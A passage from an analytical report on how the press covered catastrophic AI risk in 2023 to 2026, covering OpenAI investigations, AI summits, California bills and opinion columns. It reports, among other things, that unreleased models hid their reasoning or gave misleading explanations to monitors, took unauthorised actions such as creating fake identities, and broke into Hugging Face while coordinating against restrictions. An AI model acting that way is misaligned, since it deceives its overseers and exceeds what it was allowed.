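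Piper's explanation of why she pursued the story complicates the usual complaint about criti-hype, because it shows that a reporter can take a company's claims about its technology seriously without trusting the company. She had covered OpenAI since 2018, and says many other journalists treated its talk of transforming the world as something every start-up says to raise money. Piper took it seriously and so examined the company more closely.

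### Two long investigations

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not take part. The book and a related *Atlantic* article described the executives' distrust more fully than Hao's report during the crisis had. According to *Fortune* (2025), Sutskever had said he did not think Altman was the right person to have a "finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The remark is about Altman's character, but it also implies that Sutskever thought AGI could be extremely dangerous.

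The book did not produce a policy change as quick or visible as the one that followed Vox's stories. It mainly added to the record of the crisis by publishing the executives' complaints before jurors heard similar testimony. Hao argues more broadly that AI companies behave like empires, taking data, labour and natural resources from people with less power. That argument gives her a reason to focus more on present harms than on extinction.

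In April 2026, a month before the jury heard Murati, *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they had spent a year and a half on it, interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents. The documents included memos compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that both men had since founded their own AI companies.

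Old memos partly solve the problem of relying on sources who have a stake in the story. Amodei can't have written his OpenAI memos to help Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. But whoever gives documents to a reporter can choose which ones to share, and 200 pages is a tiny part of what a company produces in several years. Farrow and Marantz's many interviews are a safeguard only if some of the people they interviewed had no quarrel with Altman.

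The article's title is a question about one man's character, which was also the focus of the 2023 coverage, but its contents are broader. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast interview (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), covers possible fraud, problems with safety and alignment at OpenAI, and Altman's dealings with Gulf states. It ends with the question of whether any of the legal problems could stop or correct OpenAI's course. The question is fair, because even a very detailed investigation of a company's conduct can leave it to courts, directors or legislators to act.

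### Unreleased models and unnamed employees

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, says that many employees at the two labs no longer believe the labs can safely release their strongest models. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

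Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had relied on one unnamed source for a claim that researchers were seriously concerned. But even two dozen sources can't show how common a belief is at companies that employ thousands of people. Sources who contact a reporter, or agree to talk to one, are probably more worried than their colleagues. Mills gives no figure for "many employees", which could mean a small minority or most of the safety staff.

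Published evidence supports some of what her sources said. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and said the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trained exploratory models it didn't intend to release. The report confirms that stronger unreleased models existed, but not that they were withheld out of fear. Britain's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Neither source describes how the strongest models of November behaved, so readers had to trust Axios and its sources on that point.

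The companies replied on the record and, in the parts Axios printed, did not dispute the central claim. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The last point usefully corrects the story's emphasis on release. Unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, so a lab that did not release its best model but used it heavily for its own research would still be taking a risk.

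Outlets that retold Axios's story made the insiders' fear sound more widespread and intense, without adding evidence from inside the labs. One of Axios's own headlines had already called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some of the insiders in the article thought the problem was fixable. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) repeated the phrase for readers of celebrity news. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) appeared about five hours after the Axios article, with a photograph of a march against AI extinction.

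### Stakes, secrecy and access

Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs, but it also hides their interests. A researcher who wants more money for safety work, a manager who lost an internal argument and an employee planning to start a rival company could all give the same quotation. A reporter who can't name a source can still say whether the person works on safety, has seen the test results, or holds shares in the company or a competitor. Mills helpfully tells readers that some of her sources had direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean, but she doesn't say how many.

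Named sources may not be free to disclose the evidence behind their warnings. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained publicly that the company was putting profits and growth first. Platformer covered the complaint under the headline *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI had dropped most of its bans on criticism by then, but ordinary confidentiality rules still covered its technology. Insiders can often describe a company's priorities more freely than the test results that alarmed them, so the public may hear that they are frightened without learning exactly why. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism.

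Nobody seems to have surveyed the reporters who cover AI labs about how they work. One of the more detailed accounts is Piper's conversation with Patrick McKenzie, who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe. They describe an older arrangement in which companies gave reporters news and sometimes confirmed a mistake off the record. In return, reporters listened to the company's side and might give it time to fix the problem. McKenzie says this arrangement has largely broken down and companies now see little benefit in answering awkward questions.

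Piper blames both sides. She says reporters with quotas have little time to develop expertise. Former *New York Times* employees told her that the newspaper expected its technology reporters to look for wrongdoing, but others at the newspaper told her they had felt no such pressure.

Dependence on access is mainly a problem for product coverage. A reporter who wants to try a new model before its launch, or to interview the chief executive, needs the company's goodwill. Piper and Hao could write about OpenAI without its cooperation because they had former employees and documents as sources. Such sources are less useful for reporting on the strongest unreleased models, which only people inside the lab, or outsiders it lets in, can test. Refusing to talk to reporters can also hurt the company. Piper thinks that a few years earlier OpenAI would probably have answered her email off the record,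 and might have dropped the exit clause before she published anything.

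## Coverage of AI laws and international summits

Laws and summit declarations are public, unlike most of what happens inside AI labs, so readers can check a headline against the document it describes. Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of how the press covered the AI summits held since 2023 or California's two main AI safety bills. The comparisons here use a handful of reports from November 2023 to December 2026, so they can illustrate how the press treats catastrophic risk when it becomes a political story, but they can't show what most newspapers printed.

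Research on AI news in general suggests that political stories should be fairly negative. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, reviews an analysis of English-language news about generative AI. In that analysis, coverage rose sharply around policy debates and technical breakthroughs. Articles on business tended to be positive or neutral, while those on security and regulation tended to be neutral or negative.

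### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some newspapers had linked the summit to extinction months earlier. A headline in *The Times*, which Nerlich reproduces in her University of Nottingham post, said the United States would join a summit "to rein in 'existential' AI risk".

The Associated Press article *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023) also opened with catastrophic risk, reporting that 28 nations had agreed to contain potentially "catastrophic" dangers. Chan and Lawless then wrote that some scientists think AI could threaten humanity's existence. They quoted three politicians (from Britain, the United States and China), an AI company's chief executive and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also noted that the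 nations' declaration was light on details and proposed no way to regulate AI.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, brought near-term harms into the coverage. She mentioned a pensioner who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and said that such harms "also feel existential" to many people. A researcher searching for the word "existential" would count her remark as coverage of extinction risk, although she was arguing for attention to near-term harms.

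AP covered the February 2025 Paris summit as a story about rivalry. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) opened with Vice President JD Vance warning that too much regulation could cripple the industry. The version published by The Washington Times (2025) then described a three-way split between a hands-off America, a strict Europe and a China "vying for dominance in the global race". Newsday's version described China's decision to sign the summit statement as part of "the tussle for AI supremacy".

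Only some versions of the story mention the possibility of disaster. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) mentions critics who warn that the technology could set the stage for the "downfall" of human progress. The Washington Times describes the split in almost the same sentence but leaves out the critics.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, investment had become a main theme. *Fortune* covered all three summits, and its headlines changed in much the same way as AP's openings. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) covered the first summit. For Paris, the magazine republished AP's reporting as *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*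 (Nolan, 2026) covered the New Delhi summit.

| Summit | How AP's report opened | What *Fortune*'s headline stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Nations agree to contain "catastrophic" risks | A start to "the global fight for AI safety" |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vance warns against "excessive regulation" | AI matters as much as the steam engine, and regulation could kill it |
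| New Delhi, February 2026 | (no AP report in this set) | A declaration and "a $200 billion boost" |

Dawn's report from New Delhi, *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), was less upbeat than some others. Its first sentence reported that critics found the summit's declaration too generic to protect the public. The 86 countries that signed it, including the United States and China, made no concrete commitment to regulate AI.

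### Did reporters drop safety, or did governments?

The competition frame displaced safety in reports on the Paris summit, partly because politicians and the hosts had shifted their own focus. Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to GZERO Media. The hosts also changed the event's name from a "Safety" summit at Bletchley Park to an "Action" summit in Paris and an "Impact" summit in New Delhi. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the New Delhi meeting moved the global agenda away from safety and towards spreading and adopting the technology, so a report mainly about extinction would have misdescribed that meeting.

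Reporters could still have covered the shift from safety to growth as a safety story. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was too vague, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The academic Ali Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement contains nothing concrete about AI's risks. It also doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. At least one trade publication, MLex, did make the shift its main story, in *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025).

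One headline made the Paris statement sound much more concerned with safety than it was. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) suggests that two governments had rejected limits on dangerous AI, but the statement contained no such limits. The article itself describes a call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes a list from the statement that includes "safe" along with "open", "ethical" and "transparent". A British spokesman complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

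### Two California bills with the same label

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) quotes the bill as requiring developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks" of "critical harms". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

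Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to standards based only on a model's size and computing power, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In his veto message, he argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous and that the bill could hold back innovation. A story that presents the veto as a victory for innovation over safety leaves out the first argument, which implies that the bill covered too few models.

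A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers. The law does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or require outside audits or a way to shut a model down.

AP's headlines on the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53 both used the phrase "AI safety measures." The phrase is accurate for both bills, but it doesn't convey the most important difference between them. SB 1047 would have required companies to take care that their models did not cause a disaster, while SB 53 mostly requires them to tell the public and the state what they are doing to prevent one.

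The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. SB 53 applies it to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. That is far smaller than the disasters that people who warn of extinction have in mind. The definition can still include cases in which a model evades its developer's control.

Conflict within the industry was easier for reporters to cover than the text of SB 1047. In August 2024, TechCrunch wrote in a headline that the bill aimed to prevent AI disasters "but Silicon Valley warns it will cause one". The joke equates mass casualties with damage to an industry. It also makes the industry sound united, when companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, but Anthropic said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

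More than 100 actors, directors and others in the entertainment industry, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, also signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Their names gave editors a reason to cover a technical bill for readers who would otherwise have ignored it. But an actor's signature is not evidence of whether the auditing rules would work, so a story focused on the letter would need another source to explain those rules.

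### Early access to American models

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Much of the reporting concerned industry's influence over it. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and found that the government's review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

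The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) correctly describes the system as voluntary. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework and says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But the headline leaves out that officials decide which models to cover by testing their "advanced cyber capabilities". A reader worried about biological weapons or loss of control could easily assume the government would test for those too, which the order does not require.

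Some reports also misstated the timing of the review. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) described a review 30 days before "a full public release". Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before a company gives the model to other "trusted partners", which could happen well before the public release. NTD's headline, unlike the Examiner's, made clear that the order was about cybersecurity.

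After June, checking headlines against the order became less useful because officials had not published the framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still secret.

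*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) covered an exemption that could greatly affect catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park, Bengio had warned that once a company releases an open model, anyone can adapt it "for malicious purposes".

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The word "vetting" in that headline suggests that officials can reject a model, which seems too strong for a voluntary scheme. But a headline that repeated the order's word "voluntary" would have been faithful to the text while giving readers a poor idea of how much power the government was using.

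### The Manchester Compact

Loss of control led the news again on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about the risks, independent experts can check their work, and the public can trust that AI is a force for good. None of these aims limits how capable a model may be.

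Reuters and AP covered different parts of the story. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, lists the four aims and adds that Burnham thought waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. It does not mention American opposition. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an AP report on ABC News, does not list the aims but contrasts Burnham with Trump, who wants to win a race against China and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

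Neither agency quoted a scientist in its 2026 report. AP quoted only Burnham and Trump, and Reuters quoted only Burnham, so readers had no independent opinion on whether AI that builds better AI without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", as Burnham said. Jill Lawless, who wrote the AP report, had also co-written the agency's report from Bletchley Park, which quoted Bengio, among others.

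His warning drew on a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. AP reported that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Reuters report on bdnews24 attributed this assessment to Burnham and said he made it "in a letter from" the institute, confusing the letter's recipient with its author. The mistake matters because readers may well trust a technical body more than a politician. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) correctly credited the institute with the view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

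The trade site IT Pro's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), went further. Burnham's office had said that the *development* of AI might soon involve few or no people. Software that designs its successor without human help could still be under human control when people use it. The institute worries that automated development might lead to a loss of control, but the headline leaves out that step and its uncertainty.

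Both agencies also mentioned a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which Burnham said involved AI tools. The attack made the danger concrete, but it was a near-term harm and weak evidence that AI could escape human control.

### The case for political framing

Critics of political coverage can point out that readers of the Paris reports learned who was ahead but very little about what could go wrong. The best defense of this coverage is that catastrophic risk depends on decisions that few people can make. A scientist can explain how a model might evade its developers, but readers also need to know who could order the developers to stop, and whether that person wants to. The University of Manchester makes a similar point in the summary of its study of three newspapers, arguing that the power struggles in the coverage show that AI is a political and social issue, not just a technical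 one.

AP's report on Burnham supports this defence. AP reported that the American government's AI testing body gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That figure is more useful to a voter who cares about extinction than another estimate of how likely extinction is.

The defence is weaker when reporters name the decision-makers without explaining what they decided. A reader who knew that America had refused to sign the Paris statement, but not that the statement contained no concrete safety commitments, would have misjudged the consequences of the refusal. CBS's reporting on the unpublished framework avoided this problem by telling readers who was deciding how to test the most powerful models and that the public couldn't see the rules.

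## Editorials and opinion pages

Opinion writers say what governments should do about AI, while news reporters usually leave that to the people they quote. Opinion pieces have three main formats. An unsigned editorial usually comes from an editorial board and is the only one of the three that states the news organisation's position. A staff column gives the view of one regular writer, and a guest essay gives the view of an outsider whom the editors chose to publish.

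Reprints make it easy to mistake a columnist's view for the newspaper's own. *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), published in *The Straits Times*, is a column by John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, so it states neither newspaper's position. *Newsday* likewise ran a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson.

Most of the editorials and columns discussed here date from April to October 2026. They are not a random sample, and few are editorials from the largest newspapers, so they show which arguments writers made but not how common each argument was.

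### Positions that outlets took in their own name

*The Economist* published an editorial on AI in May 2015. It conceded that human-level AI might be distant but said "it is prudent for societies to plan for how to cope", as quoted by Chace in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*. The magazine thought this would be easier than it seemed, because people have long created powerful autonomous entities whose interests differ from their own, such as government bureaucracies.

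Chace calls that claim outlandish, but the comparison has some merit. A ministry can do things that no individual can, and societies have learned to restrain ministries with laws, budgets and elections. The people in a ministry can also restrain it by refusing orders, leaking documents or resigning. A large group of AI agents lacks that safeguard unless somebody builds it in.

When Donald Trump put off signing an executive order on advanced AI in May 2026, the *Washington Post*'s editorial board called the decision "prudent" while granting that the order was limited to cybersecurity, according to *This week's TACO* in the newsletter Nonzero. Nonzero groups the *Post* with people in the industry who feared that a small first step toward regulation would lead to larger ones. The government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, which made that fear look reasonable, but it used export controls,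 which did not depend on the order.

The left-wing American magazine *The Nation* wants much more public control of AI. Its April 2026 editorial, *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026), is signed by two editors but states the magazine's position. The magazine asks whether billionaires or citizens and their elected representatives will define AI, and lists threats to the economy, the climate and safety. An earlier article in the magazine, *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*, said the American government was "woefully ill-equipped to tackle the existential threat of AI". The emphasis moved from extinction to corporate power, but the magazine may not have changed its position, because only the later piece is an editorial.

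Two editorials responded to the warnings of September 2026 in opposite ways. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) mocked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for proposing to slow the pace of AI development. Its full headline includes "Shut Up And Dribble", which a television host once used to tell the basketball player LeBron James to stay out of politics. The phrase fits Amodei poorly because deciding how fast Anthropic develops its models is his job.

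In Canada, the Winnipeg Free Press editorial *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026) compared AI to a genie out of its bottle. Its main reason for concern was that AI's creators were now "frantically warning us" about it and asking governments for limits. Nine days earlier, Frampton's column in the same newspaper, *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (2026), made much the same case using the myth of Pandora's box. Both pieces rely heavily on the authority of AI's creators, so the strength of their arguments depends on the creators' own reasons.

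Chinese state media had printed a call for caution well before the September warnings. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", is an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences by a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. It shows that official Chinese outlets were willing to publish the argument, at least in English, but it is not an editorial and doesn't show that China would agree to slow down.

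### A columnist's complaint that alarm pays

A *Wall Street Journal* column republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima argues that the press rewards experts who predict disaster. The column mentions Sam Altman's firing and rehiring, so it probably dates from late 2023. The columnist writes that Hollywood doesn't make films about planes that nobody hijacks, and that an AI expert who does not stress existential risk is "condemned to invisibility", citing Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, as an example. The columnist concedes that alarm serves one purpose, telling a half-attentive public that something important is happening.

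The complaint plausibly describes who gets invited onto television, but article counts from before 2025 don't suggest that stories about doom crowded out other AI news.

The column also gives a reason for optimism. An electric switch must work millions of times in ordinary uses before anyone puts it in a nuclear power plant. AI will similarly have to prove reliable with television recommendations, drug side effects and odd traffic situations before people trust it with anything that could cause human extinction.

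This argument depends on low-stakes tests predicting high-stakes behaviour. They can for a switch, which works the same way in a lamp as in a reactor and can't detect which one it is in. But a more capable AI model may do things that its predecessors never had the chance to do. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The researcher Geoffrey Irving opposes this argument in the title of his guest essay for *TIME*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026). He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, far above the 5 percent that was typical in surveys of AI researchers.

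### "A distraction": the sceptical columns of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's essay four days later prompted columnists to ask whether the danger was real. Lennard (2026) published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in The Intercept, a left-wing American news site. She called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for companies that would rather not address the harms already known. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

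Lennard sets aside what the executives believe and focuses on the effect of their warnings. Her argument could therefore be right even if the danger is real, and it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The effect is also uncertain, since opposition to data centres grew during 2026 even though AI labs kept issuing warnings.

Other left-wing outlets made related arguments. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), an article from the site Africa Is a Country, says that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. This charge is more specific than distraction because it describes how inflated claims could hurt someone, though it applies more directly to sales talk than to warnings.

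The science writer Philip Ball made the most detailed sceptical case, in two magazines. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in The New World, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger were sincere, but objects that people asked so little of them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at a risk of more than 10 percent.

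Ball is just as unimpressed by the optimistic forecast from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. This makes his criticism of unexplained numbers hard to dismiss as partisan. But a number given without a derivation is only weak evidence, which doesn't mean the true figure is close to zero.

He is less convincing about the break-in. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he writes that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He says the AI was not out of control because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". That condition weakens much of his argument, since people who worry about loss of control expect operators to miss things.

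Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which *Prospect* published on 7 October, goes further and describes the threat of extinction as a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry may have spread the story, but it did not invent it. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and two leaders of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of these people ran an AI company, and Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI and Anthropic were founded.

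### Columns that took the warnings seriously

Some columnists thought the companies had not gone far enough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, discussed Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The admission is a better basis for concern than a probability of extinction, because it describes what researchers know now and others can check it. If it is true, developers can't rely on inspecting a model to tell whether it is safe.

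Thornhill's argument should appeal even to readers who want AI to advance quickly. He writes that it is probably worth paying attention when companies admit to releasing models they neither fully understand nor control, especially since former employees of three AI labs say the companies can't be trusted on safety. He argues that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation. Readers who think extinction very unlikely could still accept this, since a much smaller disaster would be enough to cause the backlash.

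In the newsletter essay *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asks why people would build something they think might destroy the world, and whether their fears are justified or rest on misconceptions about AI and China. Thompson starts with the Hugging Face agents, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. Because these messages record behaviour, they partly address Ball's complaint that the public was being asked to trust insiders' opinions. They show that agents can coordinate against their developers' restrictions, but not that agents could defeat a determined human response.

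*If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?* (Taylor, 2026), published by the British news organisation *Byline Times*, questioned the race between developers. Taylor wrote that nobody could dismiss the warnings as the ravings of technophobes, since they came from people who had built the systems. Expertise in building a system makes someone worth hearing on how it might fail, but it is less help in predicting how governments, armies and other institutions would respond.

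In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risk but points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat safeguards and that they will then kill everyone. Each of these steps needs its own argument. A credible forecaster should also say which observations would change the forecast, and this was missing from both Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply.

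The news site Zeteo tried to give both sides equal room. It published Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, and announced a reply for the next day by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of such warnings. Nate Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pairing him with a sceptic makes for a clear debate but leaves out the views in between.

### Does a speaker's interest make a warning false?

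Critics on the left and right agree that AI companies gain from warnings about catastrophic risk, but disagree about how. Lennard thinks the warnings help companies avoid dealing with existing harms. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Ball mentions a third possibility, that the warnings are a kind of salesmanship.

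All three could be partly true. A company might want expensive rules for advanced models and none for data centres. But Lennard reports that AI stocks fell during the latest round of warnings, and the *Free Beacon* complains that Amodei's competitors joined his call for a slowdown. It is hard to say what would count against the theory if critics see self-interest whether a company seeks or avoids regulation, and whether its shares rise or fall.

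Even a proven motive would not make the warning false. How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it if the danger is real:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. If an executive who profits from alarm would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 5 percent. Now suppose that an employee who would lose money by speaking out has a 40 percent chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. The employee's warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should raise the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 percent.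 A motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence without making it evidence of safety.

The calculation also suggests a better version of the sceptics' argument, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. People who join an AI lab because they already believe in superintelligence might warn about it whatever the evidence. Agreement among them would then add little evidence, because their opinions are not independent. This is close to Ball's view that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject.

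Warnings from people outside the labs are harder to explain this way. The academic Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. Two days after Coxon resigned, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These people may be wrong, and some have worked at AI labs or have reputations tied to the issue, but showing that they are wrong still requires an argument about AI.

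Sceptics who reject an argument because of the speaker's interests would not want others to treat their own arguments that way. Nonzero points out that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post*. By the same reasoning, readers could reject the *Post*'s editorial on Trump's order without considering whether the order was a good idea.

### Regulation without belief in extinction

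Some writers who reject or set aside the extinction argument still want governments to intervene. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale, but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames recent AI incidents on reckless experiments by labs pursuing superintelligence, which he doesn't think they will achieve. He lost patience when he heard Anthropic employees imply that they would risk mass death to realise their vision. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power.

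| Writer | View of extinction risk | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Serious | A stronger warning than Amodei's |
| Thornhill, in The Straits Times | Worth attention | Stronger safeguards |
| Current Affairs | Not needed for the argument | Less private power over AI |
| Lennard | Set aside | Attention to harms that already exist |
| Ball | A fantasy | Urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes and other present dangers |
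| Newport | Superintelligence is a fairy tale | Intervention against reckless labs |

A columnist's opinion on extinction therefore poorly predicts whether they want regulation, though it does affect which rules seem urgent. A law against deepfakes would not stop an AI agent from escaping a test. Proper security for such tests, which Mitchell says OpenAI lacked, would serve both people who fear extinction and people who only want to keep a company's software from breaking into someone else's computers.

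## Money: licensing deals, lawsuits and philanthropic grants

Columnists ask what AI companies gain from warnings about catastrophic risk, but news organisations may also have financial interests in the subject. Some license articles to AI labs, some are suing them, and some employ reporters whose salaries come from donors worried about AI. Contracts, court filings and grant records from 2022 to November 2026 show fairly well who paid whom, but they provide much less evidence about whether the money changed what anyone wrote.

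Most of the public argument has been about whether news organisations have conflicts of interest and whether readers know about them. Whether those conflicts have changed any coverage is a separate question, because an organisation that discloses a payment can still report fairly or can let the payment soften its coverage.

### What a licensing deal gives each side

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for permission to use its articles. The company may train models on the archive, let a chatbot find and summarise recent stories, or both. *The New York Times*'s contract with Amazon, for example, covers training as well as summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. Some publishers also get credits for the company's software.

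Publishers that sign licensing deals often have to open their websites to crawlers too, the programs that collect web pages. Many sites post an instruction that OpenAI's crawler should not collect their pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 484 sites removed this instruction between August 2023 and October 2024, and that many of them belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. Some of the contracts require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's site when it uses the publisher's articles.

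| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Not disclosed |
| Axel Springer (*Bild*, Politico, Business Insider) | OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros |
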